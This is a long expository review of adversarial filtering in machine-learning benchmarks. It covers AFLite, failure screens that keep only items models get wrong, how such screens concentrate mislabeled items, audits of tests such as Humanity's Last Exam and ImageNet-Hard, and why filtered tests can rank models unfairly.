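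Some of those items may have had a different kind of shortcut. In the deleted items that Le Bras and colleagues show, the premise and hypothesis share more words, and a model can use this overlap as a sign of entailment without understanding either sentence. A hypothesis-only test can't detect this clue. The researchers argue that AFLite's larger effect on the full model shows that it captures a wider range of biases than known tests do. But the accuracy figures would be the same if AFLite had deleted items that RoBERTa solved properly.

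Le Bras and colleagues concede that AFLite may remove genuinely easy items, and they suggest that future filters should also keep human accuracy from falling. In one of their examples, AFLite deleted an item whose premise describes a little girl with a hat sitting in the sand and whose hypothesis is "The girl is wearing a hat." The inference is valid and correctly labeled. A benchmark without such items cannot test whether a model makes simple inferences reliably.

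### What the outside tests add

Le Bras and colleagues' best evidence that AFLite removes shortcuts comes from tests built separately from SNLI. These tests are unlikely to contain SNLI's artifacts, so a model that has learned those artifacts should do badly on them. For these tests, the researchers used a milder filter that kept 182,000 training items. They trained RoBERTa on the full dataset, on the filtered items and on a random sample of the same size, and averaged the results over five runs.

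The most striking results are on HANS, a test in which every hypothesis reuses words from its premise. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not entail "The judge thanked the lawyer," but a model that relies on word overlap will predict entailment. NLI Diagnostics is a set of handwritten items sorted by the kind of reasoning they require, and the stress tests target known weaknesses of NLI models.

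| Test | All 550,000 items | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS: same words, different order | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS: a run of words copied from the premise | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS: a whole clause copied from the premise | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Diagnostics: world knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Diagnostics: logic | 57.8% | 53.9% | 58.7% |
| Diagnostics: who did what to whom | 72.6% | 71.2% | 69.9% |
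| Diagnostics: word meaning | 65.7% | 65.6% | 66.5% |
| Stress test: meaning | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
| Stress test: irrelevant additions | 73.5% | 73.0% | 72.0% |
| Stress test: typos | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

On HANS, models trained on the filtered data scored 6 to 18 points higher than models trained on the full dataset, with a third of the items. This would be hard to explain if AFLite had deleted only useful items. On the other seven tests, the two sets of scores are within three points of each other, with the filtered data sometimes ahead and sometimes behind. That is a good result for a much smaller training set, but not a general improvement in NLI ability.

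Even the gains on HANS are uncertain. The scores cover only the HANS items whose premise does not entail the hypothesis. AFLite changed the mix of labels in SNLI, leaving many more neutral items than contradictions. If it also made entailments rarer, a model trained on the filtered data would choose "entailment" less often and score higher on these items without understanding them any better. Accuracy on the HANS entailment items would help settle this. The results for copied clauses also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

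Le Bras and colleagues found further gains on Adversarial NLI, a test whose items people wrote in three rounds to mislead models. After further training on each round's data, the model first trained on filtered SNLI scored 65.1%, 49.1% and 52.8% on the three rounds, compared with 58.5%, 48.3% and 50.1% for the model first trained on all of SNLI. They ran each model only once and did not include a random subset of SNLI for comparison.

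The result for images is weaker. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photos that are difficult for image classifiers, EfficientNet-B7 scored 10.4% after training on the 40% of ImageNet that AFLite kept and 8.5% after training on a random 40%. It scored 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet, so the deleted images were useful too.

These experiments all test whether the filtered items are good for training. A model may learn more from hard items only because it has already mastered the easy ones, in which case the easy items would still belong in a test. The gains on HANS make it likely that many of the deleted SNLI items taught a shortcut, but they can't show what share did. They also come from a milder filter than the one that brought RoBERTa down to 62.6%.

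### WinoGrande and the original design

WinoGrande is a much larger version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. A typical item is "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large." The task is to decide whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase. Each item has a twin that differs by only a word or two. Here, "small" replaces "large", and the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase.

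In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain why the items come in pairs. Any clue outside the changed word points to the same answer in both sentences, and that answer must be wrong in one of them. For example, a model that always chooses the most recently mentioned noun gets exactly half the items right. A model can do better only by using the changed word.

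Expert-written pairs are scarce. The standard version of the original test has only 273 items, and Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, produced about three pairs an hour. So Sakaguchi and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk. To keep the workers from repeating the same kind of sentence, they had each one build a pair around a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article. The workers wrote 77,000 items, and three other workers checked each one. An item stayed if most of the three chose the right answer, they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and word association in the text around the pronoun was not enough to answer it. About 53,000 items passed.

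The builders trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of these to produce features, discarded those items, and ran AFLite on the other 47,000. Each round used 64 classifiers, each trained on 10,000 items, with a slice size of 500 and a threshold of 0.75. AFLite kept 12,282 items, or about 26%. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test split after training on a set that included most of the deleted items. The majority vote of three workers was right 94.0% of the time.

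Sakaguchi and colleagues measured the filter's success by how well the features separated items whose answer was the first option from items whose answer was the second. AFLite reduced this separation, measured by KL divergence, from 2.53 to 0.12. Deleting the same number of items at random left it at 2.51, and a filter based on single words lowered it only to 2.42. This shows that AFLite finds patterns that word counts miss. But RoBERTa had learned to choose between the two options before it produced the features, so they partly encode its answers. Deleting the items on which those answers are correct will reduce the separation whether RoBERTa used a shortcut or common sense.

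In one deleted pair, a monkey loves to play with balls but ignores blocks because he finds them either "exciting" or "dull". In another, William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" is either "weak" or "strong". Sakaguchi and colleagues point out that a model can solve both by matching positive words with the option that the sentence presents positively. Pairing the sentences does not prevent this shortcut, because the changed word reverses both the tone and the answer, but AFLite detected it. However, a person would solve these items by knowing that animals play with things they find exciting and that weak climbers stick to easy walls, which is the common sense that the test is supposed to measure.

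AFLite scores each item separately, so it often deleted one sentence of a pair and kept its twin. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the remaining items had no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. The higher figure is not surprising, because the filter keeps only a quarter of the items. If it had deleted items independently of their twins, about 74% of the remaining items would have no twin.

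When a filter deletes one item of a pair, the other loses the protection that the pair provided. Suppose a pool has 100 pairs, and something in each sentence makes the first-named option look more likely regardless of the changed word. A model that always chooses the first option gets 100 of the 200 items right. If a filter deletes those 100, the second option is correct in every remaining item, and a model that always chooses it scores 100% instead of the 50% it would have scored on the full pairs. AFLite would correct some of this, because its next round of classifiers would learn the reversed pattern and delete items that fit it. But it can only react to patterns that show up in RoBERTa's features, whereas the pairs protected against every clue outside the changed word, including ones nobody had thought of. Without both items, a tester also can't check whether a model changes its answer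 when the word changes, which is the most direct sign that it has used that word.

Kocijan and colleagues also found items in the filtered dataset that break the rules of the original test. In one, Justin has a bipolar diagnosis and Robert has anxiety, and the model must say which of them had terrible nerves. Word association is enough to choose Robert, so neither the workers nor AFLite removed an item with the kind of clue they were meant to catch. In another, a waiter couldn't cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the model must say which were square, although the sentence already states this. The UNICORN model reached 91.2% on WinoGrande in 2021, less than three points below the human score.

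## Keeping only what strong models fail: hard items or wrong labels

A failure screen, which keeps only the items that models get wrong, is the simplest kind of adversarial filtering. It needs only the models' answers, whereas AFLite has to train thousands of small classifiers. It also works for questions without answer options, so it is a convenient way to build a test that is hard for current models. However, a correct answer counts as a failure when the gold label is wrong, so the screen can also keep mislabeled items.

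### How builders use failure screens today

KMMMU is a test of Korean exam questions that include images. Lee, Son and colleagues (2026), in *KMMMU*, started with 68,214 questions from civil service exams, technical qualifications and academic olympiads. They ran four models in turn, and after each one they deleted every question that the model had answered correctly:

| Model | Questions tried | Correct, so deleted | Share deleted | Questions left |
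|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 68,214 | 18,309 | 27% | 49,905 |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | 49,905 | 8,390 | 17% | 41,515 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41,515 | 18,368 | 44% | 23,147 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23,147 | 19,681 | 85% | 3,466 |

The final test contains 5.1% of the pool. Most of its questions are multiple-choice, and guessing among four options gets 25% right on average. The first two models did about that well or worse, so filtering with them probably removed many questions at random. Most of the non-random selection happened in the last two steps.

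Before the screen, five annotators compared each digitized KMMMU question with the original document and corrected the text, formulas, images and answer key. This catches scanning errors, but not mistakes in the original exam. Official exams should contain few such mistakes, but even a few can matter a great deal after such a strict screen.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether filtering had changed the mix of questions. They converted the question texts into numerical summaries, which had similar distributions before and after filtering. This suggests that the range of subjects stayed about the same, but the comparison could not detect wrong answer keys because it used only the question texts.

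*ATLAS* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, presents 798 science problems written by experts with at least PhD-level training. The builders accepted a problem only if a group of strong models solved it in at most four of ten attempts. Writers could drop easier problems or make them harder and resubmit them. Three anonymous reviewers then judged each surviving problem for correctness, clarity and difficulty, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements.

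The best-known test of this kind is *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts in many academic fields. The builders first tried each question on leading models, and only questions that the models failed went on to expert review.

Question writers for both ATLAS and HLE know that models must fail a question for it to be accepted. Models may fail because the problem is hard or because the writer has accidentally given a wrong answer. Each time a writer revises a problem to make it harder, they may introduce a mistake, and a mistake makes the problem more likely to pass the filter.

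### Why wrong labels collect among the survivors

Suppose a pool has N items, and call the share with a wrong gold label π. The screen keeps a share c of these wrongly labeled items and a share f of all items. There are then πcN wrongly labeled survivors among fN survivors in total, so their share θ is

θ = πc / f

The share of wrong labels rises whenever filtering keeps a larger fraction of the wrongly labeled items (c) than of all items (f).

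Suppose 50 items in a pool of 1,000 are mislabeled. If screening keeps 80% of the mislabeled items and 5% of the 950 correctly labeled ones, 40 mislabeled and 47.5 correctly labeled items remain. The screened test then has about 88 items, and about 46% of them have a wrong label. The formula gives the same result with f at 8.75%, since 0.05 × 0.80 / 0.0875 ≈ 0.46.

Better models make this worse. A better model solves more of the correctly labeled items, so fewer of them survive. It doesn't get many more of the mislabeled ones "right", because it can match a wrong label only by luck or by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it. The following table keeps the retention rate of mislabeled items at 80% and varies the rate for correctly labeled ones:

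| Correctly labeled items that survive | Items in the screened test | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 230 | 17% |
| 5% | 88 | 46% |
| 1% | 50 | 81% |

The share of wrong labels rises because the models are competent. A model that guesses at random would fail mislabeled and correctly labeled items equally often, so c would equal f and the share would stay the same.

In KMMMU, filtering could turn a small error rate into a much larger one. Suppose that 1% of the answer keys in its pool were wrong, that the first two models deleted questions at random, and that 80% of the remaining wrong keys survived the last two models. Those two models kept 8.3% of the questions they tried, so about 10% of the final test would have a wrong key. The 1% and the 80% are invented, and KMMMU's real error rate could be much lower.

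Other evidence suggests that many of KMMMU's hardest questions are sound. Lee and colleagues selected 627 questions that three other models had also failed, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 52% of them correctly. A strong model will rarely match a wrong key independently, so about half of these keys are probably right.

### ImageNet with corrected labels

Measuring c and f for a real screen requires a pool whose labels other people have checked. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, each with one gold label out of 1,000 classes. Two teams have relabeled the whole set. For ReImageNet, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object and named it. For ReaL, annotators accepted or rejected classes that a set of models had proposed. Guo mainly used ReImageNet and counted a gold label as wrong if no object of that class was in the image. By this standard,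 11.1% of the labels are wrong. Using ReaL, 15.7% are wrong, and the two relabelings agree on 86% of the images.

Guo ran 103 image classifiers on this set and tested hundreds of filters that keep only the images certain classifiers get wrong. Keeping the images that ResNet-50, an older classifier, gets wrong leaves about a quarter of the set, and 28% of those have a wrong label. Guo's strictest filter kept only images that 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels all got wrong. It left 1,892 images, 3.8% of the set. ReImageNet clearly shows whether the label is right for 1,833 of them, and 61% of those have a wrong label. By ReaL's labels, the figure is 69%.

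Another 26% of the 1,833 images had a correct label but showed several labeled objects, so a classifier may have identified a different object in the image. Only 11% were the hard, valid items that such a screen is supposed to find, meaning correctly labeled images of a single object that none of the 66 classifiers identified.

Applied in reverse to these figures, the formula implies that about 21% of the wrongly labeled images survived the screen, compared with 1.6% of the correctly labeled ones. The screen removed most of the wrongly labeled images because at least one classifier gave the same wrong answer as the label. The classifiers had learned from ImageNet's training labels, so they probably picked up some of the labelers' habits. Wrong labels still dominated the screened set because correctly labeled images survived even less often.

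Guo also ranked the images by models' confidence in the given label, a standard way to find label errors, and took as many of the lowest-confidence images as the strictest screen had kept. Of these low-confidence images, 58% had a wrong label, and the two sets shared 77% of their images. A strict failure screen therefore selects mostly the same images as a label-error detector, but the builder keeps them instead of fixing or deleting them.

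### Predicting the error rate of other screens

The share of wrong labels depended mainly on how many images survived, and less on how the screen had reached that number. Guo could make a screen stricter by requiring more classifiers to fail, or by requiring one classifier to fail on several random crops of the same image. Both kinds of screen fell close to a single curve,

θ = π · e^a · f^(β − 1)

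with a ≈ 0.26 and β ≈ 0.53. Each time the share of survivors halves, the share of wrong labels grows by a factor of 2^(1 − β), or about 1.4. On ImageNet, the curve implies that a screen that keeps 10% of the images will leave about 43% with a wrong label. This can't continue forever, since the share cannot exceed 100%.

Guo fitted curves of this form, one for each way of tightening a screen, using only the 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels. Guo then tested the curves on 22 models that match images with text and 14 models that first learned from much larger collections of images. The predictions were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points for each family. Of two simple baselines, one assumed that screening doesn't change the error rate, and the other that every wrongly labeled image survives. The better baseline was off by 29 points for the first family and 39 for the second. This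 is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on one kind of model, but all of these screens used the same images.

Guo also applied the rules of three published benchmarks to ImageNet's validation images, and tried the strictest screen on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photos collected by the same procedure:

| Screen | Predicted share of wrong labels | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule: four models all fail | 41.5% | 41.4% |
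| ImageNet-Hard's rule: one model fails on 324 crops of the image | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule: one model, choosing among 200 classes, fails on ten crops | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet-V2: all 66 classifiers fail | 45.7% | 66.7% |

The prediction was far off for ImageNet-A because its rule lets the model choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes, so the model can't confuse the object with anything in the other 800. It then fails on fewer images, which makes the screen look stricter, but the restriction removes wrongly and correctly labeled images at similar rates. When Guo allowed all 1,000 classes, the prediction came within 4 points of the measured share.

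The curve underestimated the problem on both ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten classes, and only 0.8% of its test labels are wrong. The best classifiers get almost all of the correctly labeled images right, so a strict screen removes most of those, and mislabeled images make up much of what remains. In one case, 7 of the 13 surviving images were mislabeled. A pool with few wrong labels can therefore still produce a screened test with a high share of them. The curve is only a rough warning for a new pool, and a builder would have to check a sample of the survivors to estimate that share reliably.

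VQA v2 shows a related effect with ambiguous items. Ten people answer each question about a picture, and the most common answer becomes the official one. For the question "What is this man doing?", the official answer is "dissecting worm", which two of the ten people gave. Others wrote "examining", "watching" or "science". Guo called an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten people gave it. In a sample of 50,000 questions, 19% had a disputed answer, compared with 66% of the questions that six models all failed. A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong, but it makes a poor gold label when a builder keeps only one answer per question.

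### What corrected labels change in ImageNet-Hard

Guo also audited ImageNet-Hard itself, because running a benchmark's rule on ImageNet doesn't establish how many errors the published benchmark contains. The benchmark's builders also used other images and cleaned up the results. About half of ImageNet-Hard's 10,980 images come from ImageNet, so ReImageNet's labels could be used for 5,464 of them. Of these, 32% showed none of the answers that ImageNet-Hard accepts. The other half consists mostly of sketches and photos of objects in unusual positions. One annotator labeled 200 of these without seeing model answers, could decide on 143, and found a wrong label in 41% of those.

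If a third of the labels are wrong, correcting them should change the scores a great deal, though the size of the change depends on whether the scorer still accepts the old labels. When Guo added the correct classes to the accepted answers but kept the old labels, the best model's score on the ImageNet half rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. About half of that model's original errors were on images for which none of the accepted answers was correct.

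When Guo counted an answer as correct only if its class was in the image, and left out images that contained no ImageNet class, the same model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The correction turned 26% of the model's errors into correct answers but also removed 13% of its successes, which had matched wrong labels, so the two kinds of scoring error had nearly canceled out. The ranking of the models changed little, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places.

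The wrong labels do more harm to other uses of the benchmark. A researcher who studies models' failures to learn what is difficult for them will spend much of the time on mislabeled images. The original scores also understate how close models are to a perfect score.

### Humanity's Last Exam and other answer keys

Checking an answer in HLE takes more expertise than checking the label of a photo, and audits have produced different error rates. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, had one of its agents and a group of outside experts check 321 chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. HLE's builders then ran their own check and estimated an error rate of 18%.

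HLE's physics questions have similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) selected 99 that were text-only and required several steps of reasoning. In 16 of them, the official answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest audit. A team at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions with the help of outside experts and several leading models. They judged 668 questions sound as published and revised 1,143. The other 689 remained uncertain, often because the experts disagreed or a question needed knowledge the team lacked. Some of the 1,143 revised questions were already usable, because the team changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scoring.

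One of the corrected questions is about speculative decoding, a way of making language models faster. A draft model proposes the next word, and a target model accepts it with probability

r = min(1, P_target / P_draft)

where the two P's are the probabilities that the models give to the word. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate if the same model plays both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. HLE's official answer was "less than 1", because different calculation routines on a graphics chip produce slightly different rounding errors. A model that understood the algorithm would have lost the point.

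Zhai and colleagues retested leading models on the text-only questions, and seven of them scored about 8 to 12 points higher. On the items whose question or official answer had changed, scores rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. For most of the models, the overall gain was about 26% of the gain on these items, which implies that roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had a changed question or answer, if scores on the others stayed the same. The seven models kept the same order, except that the corrections broke a tie.

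Some of the gain may come from how the audit worked. Zhai and colleagues compared the official answers with eight attempts by each of several models, and also looked at repairs that models proposed. Experts made the final decisions, but they may have been more likely to notice an error when models disagreed with the official answer than when models made the same mistake. The corrected answers would then favor models slightly.

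These audits don't measure how many of the wrong labels are due to the failure screen. Questions at the edge of human knowledge are hard to write, and many would have wrong labels even without the screen. Separating the two causes requires comparing label error rates between questions that models fail and questions from the same source that models solve.

*From Small to Large* (2026) makes this comparison for medical exam questions. After twelve models answered the questions, another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audited the answer keys for 612 of the questions without seeing the twelve models' answers. The sample included 107 questions that all twelve had missed, 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 that all twelve had solved.

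The auditor's objections held up for 125 questions. These included at least 59 of the 107 questions that every model had missed (55%), 60 of the 445 on which the leading models disagreed (13%), and at most 6 of the 60 that every model had solved. Most of the problems in the group of 445 were ambiguous questions or a second defensible answer, and only four answer keys were plainly wrong. The differences in rate between the groups match the survivor formula's prediction. But the auditor is also a language model and may share some mistakes with the models that missed the questions, and clinicians have yet to confirm its judgments.

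Failure is a stronger sign of a wrong answer key when the models also give the same alternative answer. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran twelve models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They found 69 questions where the models' shared answer differed from the key. The key was wrong in 63 of these, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. A builder who kept only the MMLU questions that these models fail would keep all 63 with wrong keys, because they look like questions that are too hard for current AI.

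Results from other exams are more mixed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on 90 statistics questions from four exams and checked the multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly. Two had wrong keys, both from a high school exam. The others were difficult, needed an image, or referred to another question that the models couldn't see. The sample is small, but it shows that the share of wrong keys depends on the source, and that models may fail an item with a correct key because something is missing from it.

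This happens with images as well. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (2026) describes DatBench, DatologyAI's cleaned-up collection of tests for models that handle images and text. The team discarded 42% of all the items in one set of questions about road scenes. Some had wrong labels, and others had pictures so poor that even a person couldn't recognize the object. Most of the other sets had fewer such items. A model can only guess at an object that nobody can recognize, so a filter that keeps only the items models fail will usually keep items with such pictures.

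Some wrong keys come from added answer options rather than from screening. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the builders dropped questions that more than four of eight models answered correctly. They also used a language model to write extra wrong options, raising the number of options from four to ten. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined six faulty items that another benchmark had taken from MMLU-Pro and traced most of the errors to these extra options. Some of the added options could also be defended as correct, the same problem SWAG's builders had with machine-written endings.

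### Whether people can repair a screened test

Benchmark builders can reasonably reply that they use models only to find difficult items and rely on people to make sure those items are correct. *ATLAS* calls this a "dual-filter" system, in which models select for difficulty and reviewers ensure that the difficulty doesn't come from a flaw in the problem.

In the worked example, the screen left 40 mislabeled items and 47.5 correctly labeled ones. Just to get back to the original error rate of 5%, reviewers would have to find and remove about 94% of the mislabeled items without rejecting any good ones. When Guo mixed in images with known labels, the annotator rejected none of the correct labels but missed 4 of the 14 wrong ones, or 29%. At that rate, about 11 of the 40 mislabeled items would remain, and 19% of the remaining items would still be mislabeled. Fourteen images are too few for a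 precise estimate, but checking image labels is much simpler than checking a PhD-level chemistry problem.

In principle, reviewers get the same result if they work before the screen. If they miss 29% of the 50 mislabeled items in the full pool, and 80% of those survive the screen, about 11 remain again. But they would have to check 1,000 items before the screen and only 88 after it. Reviewers who work after the screen can therefore spend about eleven times as long on each item, if the builder gives them the time.

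According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the experts who reviewed HLE's questions spent only a few minutes on each one and did not have to check the answer in full. ImageNet-Hard's builders reviewed the images left after filtering by hand, removed 2,280 with debatable labels, and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. By ReImageNet's labels, 32% are wrong in the ImageNet half of the benchmark. The builders didn't describe how they made their estimate, so the two numbers may rest on different standards, but the review clearly missed many errors.

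Other cases, such as ImageNet-A, support the builders' reply. ImageNet-A also began with a failure screen, and annotators then selected images that clearly showed a single object. Guo's annotator labeled 200 of its images and found a wrong label in 10% of the 140 that could be decided, which is no higher than the 11.1% for ImageNet as a whole. The result is uncertain because the annotator marked the other 60 images unclear. If all of those were wrong, the error rate would be 37%. The review may also be only part of the explanation, since letting the model choose among only 200 classes lowers the share of wrong labels among the images the screen keeps.

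AdVQA is a stronger case. People wrote questions about pictures to try to fool a model, and AdVQA kept the ones that did. Two other people then judged whether each question was valid and whether the model's answer was wrong, and a third broke ties. Guo expected AdVQA to have more disputed answers than VQA v2, but it had fewer, 10.5% compared with 19.2%. AdVQA uses different pictures and its writers had different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the review, but it does show that a test built from model failures can have less disagreement than an unscreened one.

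The successful reviews covered questions that an ordinary person can answer by looking at a picture. To review a research-level question properly, an expert must solve it independently or at least check every step of the solution. If the reviewer only reads a plausible explanation and finds no fault in it, the errors most likely to remain are those that also convinced the writer. ATLAS requires more of its reviewers than HLE did, since three of them judge whether each problem is correct. An independent audit of its answers would show whether that is enough.

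Studying the models' mistakes on the finished test cannot replace such an audit. *ATLAS* sorts 200 answers marked wrong into categories such as "numerical discrepancies" (27%) and "contradictory conclusions" (7%). These categories describe how a model's answer differs from the official one, so if the official answer is wrong, a model's correct answer will be placed in one of them too.

Models can help with the review, but their reliability varies widely between sets of images. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol check image labels and counted a label as wrong if both rejected it. The models together found 68% of the known errors in one set of screened images, but only 40% in the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard. In ImageNet-A, they found 1 of the 14 errors that the annotator had found. A builder who relied on these models without comparing them with people on the same kind of image would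 have concluded that ImageNet-A had almost no errors.

Guo also ran a much more thorough check, this time on the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had missed. Before the check, another 36 models scored 22% on these images on average, and about half of their errors were on images with wrong labels. For the check, Guo kept only the images that both relabelings confirmed as showing the labeled class and nothing else. The same 36 models scored 44% on these, compared with 79% on the full validation set. The remaining test was therefore hard and correctly labeled, but very small. Only 444 of the 5,735 images passed, and only 41 of 1,892 passed when Guo started from the images that all 66 classifiers had missed. Some of the rejected images had correct labels but failed because they showed several objects or because the two relabelings disagreed.

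## Whether filtered tests rank models fairly

Even if reviewers removed every wrong label from a filtered test, its scores could still mislead people who use them to compare models. A good benchmark should be hard enough that models still make mistakes, rank better models above worse ones, and cover the skills the task requires. Filtering against a model ensures only the first of these directly.

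An invented example shows how a test can become harder and get worse in the other two respects. Model A answers 800 of the 1,000 items in a pool correctly, and the builder keeps the 200 that A fails. Model B also gets 800 right, but only half of its 200 mistakes are on items that A fails. Model C, an improved version of A, gets 850 right, and 140 of its 150 mistakes are on items that A fails.

| Model | Score on the full pool | Score on the 200 items A fails |
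|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 50% |
| C | 85% | 30% |

The filtered test is harder for all three models, but it ranks B above C, the better model. It also leaves out the 100 other items that B gets wrong. If those items are all about negation, which A handles perfectly, then the filtered test has no items about negation and can't show that B is weak at it.

### AFLite with 18 adversary models

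Phang and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models. They filtered the development sets of SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. The 18 adversary models ranged from a tiny version of BERT, which scored 60% on MultiNLI, to the largest versions of Microsoft's DeBERTa, which scored about 90%.

Le Bras and colleagues had filtered training and evaluation data together, but Phang and colleagues changed AFLite so that its small classifiers learn only from training items. In each round, the classifiers also label the evaluation items, and the algorithm deletes every evaluation item labeled correctly at least 75% of the time. The first round usually removed more than half of the evaluation items. The researchers then trained each of the 18 models on the unfiltered training data and scored it on every filtered set.

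Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa (chance is about 33%). Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less, and most models stayed far above chance.

A few of the weakest models scored slightly higher as the adversaries got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb, and that filtering with a weak adversary keeps the items on which those rules fail. A strong adversary can solve such items, so the filter removes them. If that is right, difficulty is not a single scale, and which items count as hard depends partly on the model used as the filter.

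The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. On SNLI and MultiNLI, strong adversaries badly disrupted it. On the two common-sense tests, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied. A model usually dropped several places, and never rose, when the adversary shared its base model (the pretrained network both started from). In a 2022 version of the study, Phang and colleagues added TextFooler, which rewords items to make a model fail, and again found unstable rankings.

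Stronger adversaries also selected items on which people disagree. Annotator agreement was 88.5% on the full MultiNLI dev split and 88.1% on SNLI's, but 73.2% on both after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa. On the items deleted in the first round, agreement was about 90%, whichever model did the filtering. A gold label needs three votes out of five, so no item can fall below 60%, and 73% is quite close to that minimum. Comparisons between models on such a test therefore depend heavily on items whose labels people dispute. Phang and colleagues could not determine how many of these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. But bad labels do not always change a ranking much. Guo's corrections to ImageNet-Hard moved no top-ten model by more than two places.

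### Noise or bias

Phang and colleagues offer two explanations for the unstable rankings. The filter may be biased against certain models, or the remaining items may be so hard that the models are mostly guessing, which would make their ranking partly random.

Noise could plausibly affect the ranking of models on MultiNLI. After filtering with the strongest adversaries, all 18 models scored between roughly 35% and 45%, so models with adjacent ranks were about 0.6 points apart on average. If 2,000 items were left, a score of 40% would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, and chance alone would often swap adjacent models.

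Filtering is biased against models that share a base model with the adversary, and noise does not explain this penalty. If filtering only shuffled the rankings, models at the bottom would tend to rise, because they cannot fall. But when a model's own base model did the filtering, no bottom-ranked model rose, and nearly all the others fell. Much of the reshuffling among other models on SNLI and MultiNLI could still be noise. Noise is a weaker explanation on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models were not guessing, although a smaller test always makes close rankings less certain.

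The distinction matters to a builder because collecting more items of the same kind would reduce the noise but leave the bias unchanged.

### Tests that people wrote to fool a model

Phang and colleagues also looked at two datasets whose writers saw a model's answers and tried to make it fail. In Adversarial NLI (ANLI), that model was BERT-Large in round 1 and RoBERTa-Large in rounds 2 and 3, and the dev and test sets contain only items it got wrong. After training on SNLI and MultiNLI, about half of the models scored at chance on round 1. Most scored at chance on rounds 2 and 3, where only the largest DeBERTa models did better.

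RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the two rounds where it had been the adversary. Guessing would get a third of the items right, and weaker models did about that well. The low score is therefore better evidence of how the writers chose the items than of RoBERTa's ability.

AdversarialQA has three sets of questions about passages, each written to fool a different model: BiDAF (an older neural network), BERT-Large or RoBERTa-Large. Stronger adversaries again led to lower scores for all models, but the better models still did relatively well. Only two of the three adversaries, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, were among the 18 models in the study, so these datasets provide little evidence about how much lower a model scores on questions written to fool it.

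In *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman uses the term "ranking artifacts" for predictable patterns in a ranking that don't come from ability. If a test consists only of items that one system fails, that system scores zero, and similar systems score low. For example, all four models that filtered KMMMU would score zero if its builders reused the models' recorded answers.

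Bowman argues that such a test can't measure absolute ability either. Anyone who ever makes a mistake would score 0% on a test made up entirely of questions they get wrong, but that wouldn't show that they can't read. Bowman still considers adversarial data useful for training models, studying their behavior and comparing the robustness of a known set of models.

This criticism fully applies only to tests built entirely from one system's failures. It applies less to AFLite, which doesn't use the adversary's answers, and to the many newer benchmarks that keep items some of the filtering models solve.

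### The argument from lost coverage

Bowman and Dahl object to adversarial filtering for a reason that would remain even if the ranking were stable. Their argument has five steps:

1. A benchmark is valid only if a clearly higher score is strong evidence that a model is better at the task.
2. For that, its items must test the full range of language and skills that the task involves.
3. A filter that keeps the adversary's failures can remove nearly all items that test skills the adversary has already mastered.
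4. The remaining items then cover only part of the task.
5. A model can therefore improve its score without getting better at the task as a whole, so the score is weaker evidence of ability.

Bowman and Dahl add that this gives researchers an incentive to build models that are different from the adversary without being better. A model can top the ranking by making fewer mistakes than the adversary or by making different ones, because filtering has removed the items that would reveal them. A developer could avoid the adversary's pretraining data so that the two models' mistakes overlap less. In the invented example, B beats C because its mistakes overlap less with the adversary's. Bowman and Dahl conclude that collecting items that models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark.

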